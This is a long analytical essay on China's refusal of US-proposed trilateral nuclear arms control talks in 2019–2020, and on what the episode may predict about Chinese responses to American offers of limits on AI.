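# China's refusal of trilateral nuclear arms control talks and what it predicts about AI offers

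## The American proposal of 2019 and 2020 and China's answer

Between the spring of 2019 and the end of 2020, the Trump administration tried to bring China into nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia. China refused each time, arguing mainly that its arsenal was a small fraction of the size of theirs. The episode now comes up in discussions of limits on artificial intelligence (AI) because it is a fairly recent case of the United States asking China for mutual limits on a technology that both treat as vital to their security.

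The last agreed limits on American and Russian strategic weapons lapsed in February 2026 (Messmer, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, 2026). By March, the second Trump administration was again pressing for a three-way deal, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). As Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, prepared to meet in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) saw no prospect of talks on warhead numbers, which China had already ruled out, but some hope that the two leaders would discuss the nuclear dangers of AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a discussion from the same year, the host wondered whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might one day be a model for negotiating AI safety.

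### The treaty and the arsenals

The episode centered on New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and it allowed on-site inspections at short notice. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it for up to five years. An American official told reporters in March 2020 that an extension would take "nothing more than an exchange of diplomatic notes" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control*).

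Deployed warheads are those mounted on missiles or kept at bomber bases. A state's stockpile also includes warheads in storage and those for short-range weapons, and New START did not limit it. This omission mattered a good deal to the Trump administration, whose arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, complained in *Arms Control and the Man* (2020), an interview with the Washington research institute FDD, that the treaty covered roughly 90% of the American arsenal and only around 40% of the Russian.

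The usual figures for 2020 were about 6,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and about 300 for China. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* gives these numbers, and the 6,000 include retired warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) counted about 3,800 active American warheads against perhaps fewer than 300 operational Chinese ones. The Pentagon's estimate for China in September 2020 was in the low 200s, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shifts Arms Control Strategy with Russia*, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's was about 320. Across these counts, the American lead ranged from about twelve to one to about thirty to one. Chinese officials could reach the higher ratio by comparing the highest American count with the lowest Chinese one.

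China's argument rests on its no-first-use policy and the P5 process. No first use is its declared policy never to use nuclear weapons unless someone attacks it with them. Billingslea thought the policy had so many caveats that it was worthless. The P5 process is a set of informal nuclear consultations among the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers. China kept offering this forum instead of a three-way negotiation.

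### A call without a proposal

In April 2019 White House officials said that Trump wanted a new treaty that would include China and cover "all the weapons, all the warheads, all the missiles". On 3 May Trump told reporters that he had already raised it with the Chinese during trade talks and that they "very much would like to be a part of that deal". Three days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Geng Shuang, said that China "will not participate in any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement" and that the United States and Russia should reduce their own stockpiles before others took part. CNN's *China 'will not participate' in Trump's proposed three-way nuclear talks* (2019) reported both statements. It also cited Alexandra Bell, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, who said that the only reason to bring up China was to avoid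 extending New START, a suspicion that persisted afterwards.

American and Chinese officials did meet that summer. On 24 July Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, met Fu Cong, head of the arms control department at the Chinese Foreign Ministry. *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2019), the ministry's notice of the meeting, describes only an exchange of views on "nonproliferation and other topics of common concern", held at Ford's request.

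Then, in early August, the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement under which Washington and Moscow gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. American officials blamed Russian cheating and also pointed out that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of such missiles. Fu held a press briefing on 6 August. Most of it was about the missiles and what China would do if the United States put its own in Asia ("everything is on the table"), but he also gave the fullest Chinese answer so far on three-way talks. His main reason for refusing them was the gap between the arsenals. China had "no interest" in such a negotiation and was hardly "in a position" to take part (Fu 2019, *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong*). When a reporter asked what conditions would change that, he named none and talked about the test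 ban treaty and the P5 process. Asked whether the refusal extended to any successor to New START, he said it did.

Still, Fu included qualifiers, saying that it was unreasonable to expect China to join "at this stage" and that deeper American and Russian cuts would "create conditions for other countries to participate". Chinese officials repeated the second statement, with small changes, throughout the following year.

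In December 2019 the United States made a smaller request. Ford formally invited China to begin a two-way "strategic security dialogue" on nuclear risk reduction and arms control, according to State Department wording carried by Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency. The talks would not include Russia, and neither country had to accept limits on its weapons as a condition of joining. Reif and Bugos reported that China had not replied by April. Yet a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman had said on 6 March that China was "always open" to two-way exchanges with the United States on strategic security.

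In February 2020, nine months after Trump reportedly told officials to draft a three-way proposal, there was still not "even the hint of an outline" (Defense One, 2020). On 5 March Trump promised "a bold new trilateral arms control initiative" but gave no date. According to press reports at the time, the White House was having trouble finding anyone willing to lead the negotiation.

### Billingslea and the empty seats

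Trump named Billingslea special envoy on 10 April 2020, according to *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Morrison, 2020), the transcript of Billingslea's first public appearance in the role, on 21 May. Billingslea had spent three years at the Treasury working on financial pressure against foreign adversaries and had earlier advised Senator Jesse Helms, a determined opponent of arms control treaties.

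Billingslea said the next agreement had to cover all nuclear warheads, including short-range ones, provide for better inspections and monitoring than New START, and include China. Any extension of New START would depend on progress toward such an agreement. He said Russia "must help bring China to the negotiating table", and that China should reverse its nuclear buildup and "engage us bilaterally and trilaterally with the Russians".

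His host, Tim Morrison of the Hudson Institute, asked him what the United States had that China wanted. Billingslea replied that he was "much more interested in what China needs to do". He argued that the NPT obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, and that China was failing to meet that obligation. He did name one thing China might want, the status of a great power, and said that Washington would gladly show it that respect at the negotiating table. He hinted at economic and military pressure if China stayed away, and said that if it came to an arms race, "we know how to spend the adversary into oblivion". He did not foresee any limits on American missile defenses.

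A week earlier Andrea Thompson, formerly the State Department's top arms control official, had been blunter about the prospects. "There's no incentive for them to come to the table," she said of the Chinese (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S., Russia to Meet on Arms Control*).

On 8 June Billingslea invited China to join his upcoming meeting in Vienna with the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov. A Chinese spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, declined the next day. In a 19 June statement quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S., Russia To Hold Arms Talks Next Week* (2020), the State Department mentioned the invitation again and insisted that all three countries needed to negotiate. On 22 June, just before the talks began, Billingslea posted a photograph on Twitter of the negotiating table, with small Chinese flags in front of empty seats. He wrote that "China is a no-show" and accused Beijing of hiding a "crash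 nuclear build-up" behind a "Great Wall of Secrecy".

Fu answered on the same site: "What an odd scene!" He complained that the Americans had displayed Chinese flags without China's consent, and wondered how low they could go. China's mission in Vienna reposted the picture with the caption "US performance art?", and the Russians posted photographs of the talks with no Chinese flags in them, as Francois Murphy of Reuters reported. The next day another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, pointed out that the Americans had got the flag's design wrong (Reif and Bugos 2020, *No Progress Toward Extending New START*).

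The photograph seems unlikely to have been an attempt at persuasion, because China had publicly declined two weeks earlier and nobody expected a Chinese delegation to attend. Russia did not help Billingslea either. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said that Moscow would "not force our Chinese friends", and that if China joined then France and Britain should too, a condition the United States rejected.

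### "Down to the Chinese level"

On 8 July 2020, in the most quoted remark of this episode, Fu told reporters in Beijing that China "would be happy to participate the next day" if the United States said it was ready to "come down to the Chinese level". He immediately added, "But actually, we know that's not going to happen." On the 6,000 count, coming down to the Chinese level meant scrapping about 95% of the American stockpile before the talks began. In the same briefing he called the three-way negotiation a "hoax", borrowing one of Trump's favorite words, as CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* noted. He also said China was ready to discuss strategic stability (roughly, keeping any nuclear power from having reason to strike first) and nuclear risk reduction among the P5.

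American officials chose to treat China's response as an opening for talks. "Frankly, it sounds a little like we're pre-negotiating," Billingslea said, and on 9 July the State Department's spokeswoman, Morgan Ortagus, announced that the United States "welcomes China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations". She said Billingslea would invite the Chinese to Vienna and that they should also meet the Russians. The Chinese embassy in Washington immediately replied that China had "no interest" in joining, according to CNN.

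The next day Zhao was harsher. He said the American statement reminded him of a Chinese idiom, "a bright person who plays dumb". He said the United States knew China's position perfectly well, and that by distorting it Washington had shown the whole idea was a political trick. A more important passage in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's full text, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020* (2020), repeats the formula of August 2019. Zhao urged Washington to extend New START and then to "further drastically reduce" its stockpile, which he said would create the conditions for other nuclear states to join multilateral disarmament talks. The Arms Control Association concluded that China's position had not changed, and the wording supports that conclusion. Fu had phrased a refusal as a conditional offer, and he came close to saying so himself.

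### Russia first, China later

By the end of July the Americans were changing course. Trump told reporters on 30 July that China was "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia, and that he would deal with Russia first and then "go to China together". After another round with Ryabkov in Vienna on 17 and 18 August, Billingslea no longer insisted that China take part at once. He wanted a politically binding framework with Moscow that covered all warheads, had its own verification rules, and was designed so that China could be added. He called it "the framework going forward that China will be expected to join". In *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia*, Reif and Bugos (2020) attribute the shift to China's unalterable opposition.

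China did not change its position. Zhao repeated the refusal on 21 August, and on 27 August Fu said, in remarks published by China's Foreign Ministry, that asking China to join the talks was "neither realistic nor reasonable" at present.

The remaining effort, a deal with Russia, nearly succeeded. In October the Americans offered to extend New START for a short period if both sides froze their nuclear arsenals for as long. Billingslea announced an "agreement in principle" between the two presidents, but Ryabkov called talk of a quick deal "an illusion". On 16 October the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, proposed an extension of at least a year without conditions, and Trump's national security adviser dismissed it. On 20 October Russia said it would accept a one-year freeze after all, so long as Washington added nothing to it. Washington wanted the freeze to be verifiable, which Moscow considered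 an addition. The Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020) follows these exchanges almost day by day. The negotiations collapsed in late October, according to *Arms Control*, from CISAC, a research center at Stanford University.

Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, about two weeks before the treaty was due to expire. Early in February he and Putin extended it for the full five years, to February 2026. China had no part in the extension, and Biden did not make its participation a condition. The debate over including China continued, though no negotiation was under way. That same month the Atlantic Council (2021) published a brief in favor of three-way arms control, while conceding that some Western analysts thought it "a fool's errand".

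### What Washington asked China to accept

The American offer to China contained very little detail. No American official published a draft text for China, a limit on its warheads, or a list of what it would get in return. In the summer of 2020, Reif and Bugos found that the administration had yet to put forward a concrete proposal for what arms control with China should achieve. On 10 July, after the Americans had spent weeks asking Moscow to help bring China into the talks, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that they had put nothing on paper about a multilateral format. "Let them at least document what they have in mind," he said. In September, Reif and Bugos reported that the specific objectives for China were still missing.

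Russia, by contrast, received detailed proposals from the United States in August, according to the Congressional Research Service, for a treaty that would count all nuclear warheads and have more verification and transparency than New START. The freeze followed in October. Billingslea later explained in *Arms Control and the New START Treaty* (2020) that the Americans had wanted to settle with the Russians how to define a warhead and how many each side could keep. He said that he had suggested answers to both questions and that Russia had not responded in kind. On China, he claimed only that Moscow agreed the next treaty must be multilateral and had supplied wording to that effect, which Washington accepted. By his account, then, some text about widening the talks existed by November 2020, but he mentioned no figure for China in it.

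The terms meant for Russia give some indication of what China would have faced. Billingslea said in his December interview with FDD that he wanted a deal with Moscow because "we intend to immediately pivot and apply that to the rising Chinese threat". He wanted to do this soon, before China built up to American and Russian levels. He had also described an arrangement in which the total inventory of warheads would be "static". Together, these statements suggest a freeze that would have held China near 300 warheads and the other two countries near 6,000. But much of what he said in public would also have fitted a treaty with the same ceiling for all three, which would have had nearly the opposite effect. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, pointed out in June 2020 that an agreement to level the numbers would have to authorize China to build "dramatically more" weapons than it had. American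 officials never said whether they meant a freeze or a common ceiling.

American officials did not always agree on the format of the talks. In December 2019, Ford invited China to a two-way dialogue. Billingslea later demanded that the next treaty include China. In July 2020, James Anderson, then the Pentagon's acting head of policy, wrote that talks "need not focus on making China part of an extended New Start agreement" and asked for a broader process instead.

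China definitely turned down a place in a three-way negotiation whose announced aims were to count all its warheads, inspect them in some unspecified way, and stop or reverse its buildup. The United States had not publicly proposed a particular limit for China to reject. Billingslea's private letters to Fu may have been more specific, but Fu mentioned no draft or numbers when he later discussed them.

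### The disputed letters

There was also a dispute over whether China had even answered the American approaches. In May 2020 Billingslea said the Chinese had for decades "steadfastly refused our entreaties at every turn". In September the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said the administration had "implored the Chinese" to join its strategic dialogue. In *Arms Control and International Security Since January 2017*, on the New Paradigms Forum, Ford wrote that Beijing was not taking seriously its responsibility to negotiate meaningfully.

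On 12 November 2020 Ford and Fu both spoke at a European Union conference on disarmament, which Fu attended by video link. Ford repeated, as Fu understood it, that China had not responded to the request for two-way consultations. Fu contradicted him, and his ministry published the exchange in *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (Fu 2020). Fu said that Ford had written to him the year before, that "someone called Marshall Billingslea" had then written too, and that there had been several rounds of letters and a "not very pleasant" telephone call. He said China had told the Americans it was ready to talk, and the only question was how to meet, because Billingslea insisted on meeting face to face while Fu had proposed a virtual meeting because of the pandemic. "So Chris, you need to be updated by your colleagues," he said. He added that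 a dialogue had to rest on mutual respect, and that Billingslea had tried to turn theirs into "a venue for blackmail".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Fu's claim to have replied is clearest about Billingslea, who became envoy only in April 2020. Fu did not explicitly say that he had answered Ford's letter of December 2019, which still had no reply the following spring. Ford could have been right that his invitation went unanswered but badly out of date about everything since. Five days after the conference, Billingslea gave a long speech on China's refusal to negotiate. He called decades of attempts at dialogue "futile" and did not mention the letters or the call.

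The disagreement over format may have been real, or it may have been an excuse for either side. Billingslea had traveled to Vienna to meet the Russians in June and August, so he was asking Fu to meet in person, as he had done with Ryabkov. Fu's preference for video was unsurprising in 2020. If Fu's account is right, China refused three-way negotiations throughout but was willing to hold two-way talks, which never took place because he and Billingslea could not agree on whether to meet in person.

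## The case that China will refuse AI limits as it refused nuclear ones

Fu was willing to talk in 2020, but not to accept limits on China's weapons. On the most pessimistic reading, no American offer would have changed that, because China does not accept limits on a technology in which it is behind and still hopes to catch up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the fullest version of this argument. He was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia arms control in the first Trump administration and later led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council. He made the case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and returned to it in the Council's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* when Xi visited Washington that September.

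### McGuire's argument

McGuire writes that the American and Chinese governments both think their security depends on leading in AI, so reducing its dangers comes second. China is six months to a year behind and believes it can still win. He accepts that the two countries share some interests, since a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten both. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind, and so treat AI talks as a way to get technology. He and the Carnegie Endowment both say that in the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese side mainly wanted relief from American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

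McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. And China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which he thinks gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. Their nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, but nine months later they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

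McGuire is sure that Beijing would see any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, though he cites no Chinese statement to that effect. He concludes that China will refuse meaningful limits as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for cheating. If China did sign, he would expect it to break the agreement, partly because he considers its record on past arms commitments poor.

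The September article adds an argument from history that is not specific to China. McGuire finds no case in which two states of unequal strength agreed to regulate a critical technology on terms that ended the leader's overall advantage or restrained the weaker state while it was still competing. New START and two earlier treaties set identical ceilings for Washington and Moscow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I, 1972) froze missile numbers with the Soviet Union ahead, but it let both sides put more warheads on each missile, a technology in which the United States led.

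Under the lopsided INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not limit sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the Americans led. McGuire argues that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted these terms because he had decided his country could not afford to keep racing. By this rule, any weaker power would have refused talks in 2020 as China did, and China would also refuse an American offer on AI.

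### What Chinese strategists have written

McGuire summarizes the "struggle" claim fairly. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) traces it to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book by researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, published translated excerpts alongside its report *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015). In these excerpts, the researchers describe arms control as a way for nuclear states, especially the large ones, to defend their own superiority and weaken their opponents' forces.

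It is also incomplete, because the same authors credit arms control with lowering the risk of nuclear war and saving money, and call it consistent with the aims of China's nuclear policy. They advise caution because China's forces are "relatively small and weak", so any limit would affect them more. They recommend that China build up its strength and "lay a firm foundation for future participation". This advice fits the 2020 refusal very well, but it is a plan to join late and from a stronger position, so it does not imply that China will always refuse.

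Chinese attitudes seem to have hardened since 2013. Hiim and Trøan, two Norwegian researchers, reviewed a decade of Chinese assessments in *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century* and found that many analysts saw American arms control proposals as a trap to lock in American superiority. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu Riqiang (2025), a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, argues that China, as the weaker party, has long put building its forces ahead of reassuring others or reducing risk, and has kept a great deal secret.

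The suspicion has some basis in how Washington once negotiated. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu recounts how Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested opening the American-Soviet talks with proposals more ambitious than the one he wanted. Kissinger added a demand for on-site inspections because he knew the Soviets would reject it. They did, and the two sides settled on the plan he had preferred. A Chinese official who knows this history has reason to question the purpose of an American offer.

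The claim about Soviet concessions is harder to trace. McGuire names no text for it, and the translated excerpts from the 2013 book do not contain it. The closest independent support is an anecdote from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Beall recalls mentioning at a meeting in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart, whom he does not name, replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

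Other Chinese writers draw the opposite lesson. Wu credits the American-Soviet agreements with keeping the nuclear balance broadly stable, and he wants China to study them because he thinks it may soon have to join some form of arms control. Ge Jun, a Chinese military officer and researcher translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute, recommends confidence-building measures with the United States modeled on those of the Cold War. Some people in Beijing evidently think arms control helped ruin the Soviet Union, but the evidence does not show that this is settled military opinion.

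Others share McGuire's argument about the missing crisis. A writer who recently published a book told The Wire China that friends from the Biden administration had also said China had no "muscle memory" of the Cuban missile crisis. On a tour of four Chinese cities, he was surprised that people raised AI safety before he did. But he was meeting AI researchers and technology companies, and their worries are weak evidence of the leadership's. Susan Thornton, a former senior American diplomat, gives the argument some support in a Stimson Center article, which suggests that a military incident between the United States and China might lead to new thinking.

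The Cuban missile crisis is a weaker precedent for limits than for hotlines, though. Wu points out that the 1963 test ban did not really restrict either side's development of nuclear weapons, and that the first treaties to do so came in 1972. By then, by McGuire's own account, the United States and the Soviet Union were at overall parity. If an AI accident had similar effects, the United States and China might soon agree on ways to communicate in an emergency but still be years from limiting their models.

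### Dodge and Hochberg's objection to any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, are as pessimistic as McGuire but expect nearly the opposite behavior. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in the Washington area, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit from anything that slowed everyone else. They expect China would sign an agreement and ignore it at home, while American courts and regulators made American companies obey.

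Dodge and Hochberg also think nobody could verify such an agreement. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing changed. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and what they regard as the Soviet Union's very poor compliance with its own treaties. McGuire agrees that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify now, but he believes the two countries will eventually need one, and he wants tighter export controls partly to get it. Dodge and Hochberg propose only to deny China chips, tools and talent.

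Their claim about what China wants is the weaker part. They cite China's 2025 action plan for AI governance and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they describe as covering international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. None of that is a request for limits on AI development. The nuclear record also counts against them. If Beijing saw arms treaties as an easy way to constrain the United States, it could have joined the talks of 2019 and 2020, but it stayed away. One could answer that Billingslea wanted tough inspections, which would have made cheating harder. Even so, the refusal looks more like that of a government that avoids signing limits because it takes them seriously.

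### What this view predicts

McGuire does not go through the possible AI offers one by one, but his argument implies an answer to most of them.

| American offer | Predicted Chinese answer |
| --- | --- |
| Regular talks or a hotline | Yes, with an attempt to bring in export controls |
| Rule of conduct (a limit on how a state uses AI, whatever amount it has) | Yes where it costs China little, otherwise no |
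| Freeze at present levels | No, because it would preserve the American lead |
| Proportional cut (the same percentage for both) | No, for the same reason |
| Equal ceiling (one maximum for both) | No if it would stop China from catching up; a ceiling high enough to let China draw level would cost Washington its lead, so Washington would probably refuse |
| Looser export controls in return for safety commitments | Yes, with doubtful compliance |

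The example for the second row is the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls it sensible but thinks it is probably "a class of one", since he sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably predict for every row that China would agree and then cheat.

The meeting between Xi, Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is consistent with this view. In October 2020 Geng Shuang, by then a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, had said China would "never" take part in a three-way arms control negotiation, as China Brief's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020) recorded. In Shenzhen the three leaders declared that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration, as quoted in the Council on Foreign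 Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral Meeting* (2026), mentions no limit on anyone's weapons, so it belongs in the first row of the table. A Chinese offer to accept binding limits on its own AI development while it was still behind and still hoping to win would seriously damage McGuire's case.

Some specialists object that the table gives too much weight to its lower rows. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* includes a criticism of McGuire for treating dialogue on AI risk as a negotiation over limits. His forecast does not rule out talks about risk if they are worth having for their own sake.

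### Would a wider American lead change the answer?

McGuire sees three ways to get China to negotiate seriously. The United States could loosen export controls and let China catch up, wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or apply "maximum pressure". He favors pressure, which means closing every gap in the export controls until the American lead grows to eighteen months or two years. He thinks China would then see American AI as a grave threat and accept limits on itself to get even modest ones on the United States. He also thinks China would keep its word, for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating and then retaliate.

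But something like this has been tried. In 2020 the United States had about twenty warheads for every Chinese one on the usual figures, and Billingslea was threatening to outspend China in an arms race. China still refused, and Geng told the United Nations that it would not accept "coercion or blackmail". Hiim and Trøan warned the following year that American pressure might backfire, because Chinese leaders would find it politically difficult to give in. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, a 2019 University of Maryland working paper, instead attributes past progress to Chinese leaders' belief that other nuclear powers were moving toward China's own ideas about security.

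McGuire could fairly reply that warhead counts are the wrong measure. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), most Chinese writers on the subject think China does not need as many weapons as the United States so long as each side remains vulnerable to the other. If a few hundred warheads were enough to guarantee retaliation, several thousand extra American ones gave Beijing little new to fear. The INF Treaty supports this reply. The Soviet Union had far more of the missiles it covered and still gave up more, because it worried about American advances in missile defense and precision weapons and could not afford to keep up. A large American lead in AI might frighten Beijing in a way that a larger stockpile never did if it let American agencies break into Chinese military networks at will.

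Beall thinks pressure is already working. Every Chinese counterpart he met complained about American restrictions and then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. But McGuire himself says China has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, so a request for one is weak evidence that its position has changed.

A bigger difficulty is that China was already afraid when it refused talks in 2020. According to the 2013 book, American missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons threatened China's ability to retaliate. CNA found that Chinese writing advises the weaker side to improve its own forces when the stronger side undermines them. So fear alone is as likely to produce an arms buildup as a treaty. McGuire's remedy requires Beijing not only to be afraid but to give up hope of catching up. He thinks chips make this possible, because he estimates that China will produce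 only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. This is a real difference from warheads, which China could build for itself, but whether it would lead Xi to concede the race or to spend even more on Chinese chips is a guess.

McGuire's best precedent is also hard to reconcile with his account of Chinese thinking. He wants Beijing to do what Gorbachev did in 1987, yet he reports that Chinese strategists regard Soviet concessions as a cause of Soviet decline. If he is right about them, they will want to avoid following Gorbachev. Most of the treaties on his list were reached at parity, which suggests that letting China catch up would be the likelier way to get an agreement. John Dotson, the editor of China Brief, predicted in 2020 that China would resist nuclear limits until it had reached parity or come close. McGuire objects that letting China catch up would mean staking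 American security on Chinese goodwill.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use American leverage differently. They accept that China will not sign a deal on the pace of AI development if the deal would leave it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, which Beijing could accept without first admitting that it had lost.

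## The case that China refused unequal terms, not limits

Goldstein and Salib think Beijing could accept a limit on AI that did not fix China in second place. Chinese officials gave a similar reason for refusing nuclear talks, objecting that countries with about twenty times as many warheads were asking China for the same restraint. If that was the real reason, Beijing would likely reject unequal AI limits but consider equal ones. McGuire, however, expects Beijing to reject almost any limit while it is behind.

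### China's own account

Fu Cong gave China's official reasons most fully in August 2019 and November 2020. Fu said in 2019 that the United States and Russia bear "special and primary responsibilities" for nuclear disarmament, so they should go first. He did not think it "reasonable or even fair" to expect China to take part, because of the "huge gap" between their arsenals and China's.

China was using the phrase about responsibilities years before it refused trilateral talks. The phrase appears in its 2010 defense white paper, and in 2020 Fu linked it to the final document of the UN's first special session on disarmament and to past NPT review conferences. He also complained that American officials had begun to speak of the "three largest nuclear-weapon states". Under that label, China would have joined the states expected to cut their arsenals instead of remaining among those that could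 wait.

When a reporter asked in 2019 whether China was being hypocritical, Fu replied that France and Britain took the same position, and wondered whether anyone would call them hypocritical. The comparison is partly fair. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found in its 2023 yearbook that France and Britain largely shared China's unwillingness to enter arms control talks without preconditions. Washington also rejected Russia's demand to include them, which makes it harder to treat China's absence as unusual, although Washington had less reason to press two allies than a rival.

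Fu's other principle, which he stated in November 2020, was that it is unacceptable to pursue arms control for one's own security "at the expense of the security of others". He said such arms control would not last. He believed the Americans wanted to free themselves from the checks that other major powers place on them, and he reminded Ford of Billingslea's boast about spending adversaries into oblivion. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist then at the Carnegie Endowment's center in Beijing, had raised the same problem two months earlier. Zhao (2020) asked in *View From Beijing* "why would Beijing help" if Washington went on presenting arms control as a way to compete with it.

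Fu also accused Washington of using China as a pretext for leaving treaties. In 2019 he made this charge about the INF Treaty. He argued that if most Chinese missiles were intermediate-range, as the Americans said, they could not reach the American homeland and should have worried the United States least. This argument ignores American bases and allies in Asia. The Arms Control Association reported that in July 2020 he called the demand for three-way talks "a ploy to divert world attention" and an excuse for walking away from New START.

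Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, argued the point better in October 2020, in a discussion published as the Brookings Institution's *Arms Control and Strategic Stability* (2020). She noted that the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, which included China, and the INF, Open Skies and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, which did not, so Chinese membership seemed to make no difference to whether Washington stayed. She suspected that Washington was using China "to get itself out, not to get China in".

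Frank Rose, a former assistant secretary of state on the same panel, explained two of these exits differently. He said the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build defenses against North Korea and Iran, and left the INF Treaty because Russia had violated it. He thought bringing China into arms control was sound strategy, but that the administration had badly mishandled the diplomacy. He said the Chinese seemed to have learned of the three-way proposal from the *Washington Post*.

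In his November speech Fu also asked for new limits. He wanted countries to agree that the military use of new technologies should be limited, and to negotiate rules for cyberspace, outer space, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The results could be "legally-binding international instruments or codes of conduct", and he wanted them "as soon as possible". Fu had spent the previous year refusing nuclear talks, and the release of ChatGPT was still two years away. He proposed no text for AI and no way of checking compliance, and the rules he had in mind would govern conduct without limiting how much AI a country could have. He also accused the United States of turning export controls into a "high-tech blockade", and asked for a control system in which all countries took part as equals.

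### Terms that might have suited China

Some specialists tried to work out what fair terms would look like, which depended heavily on what the treaty would count. New START counted each warhead on a deployed missile, and counted each heavy bomber as one warhead whether or not it carried any. Since China was believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* put its total under these rules at 20, all attributed to bombers. Wu (2019) called the number "almost zero". Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and another member of the Brookings panel, said, "you cannot ask China to reduce from zero."

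Li had told the Arms Control Association in 2019 that China should consider joining a treaty that counted total arsenals instead. This would include warheads in storage, and Li thought accepting it would show the commitment to disarmament that China expected of the two countries. Billingslea also wanted to count every warhead, so on this point the American position in 2020 was closer to Li's than New START was. But Billingslea never said what would follow from the count.

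In October 2020 Li still did not want China in the New START talks, but he suggested an exchange. The United States would accept strategic stability as the basis of its nuclear relations with China, in effect giving up hope of disarming China in a first strike, and China would promise not to seek nuclear parity. Rose liked the idea. The proposal is a problem for McGuire's argument because it would have made China's numerical inferiority permanent. Li does not speak for his government, but Fu had said something similar in 2019, that China would "never aspire" to American and Russian numbers. Chinese officials seem unlikely to say the same about AI.

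Zhao's proposals were the most detailed. They appear in his chapter of *Trilateral Arms Control?*, a report from IFSH (2020), a peace research institute in Hamburg. He starts from the view, which he says most Chinese security experts hold, that arms control is a tool for preserving American dominance. To overcome it, Washington would have to accept that the aim was to manage the competition, and give something up in return for what it got. He then offers four arrangements that Beijing might find balanced:

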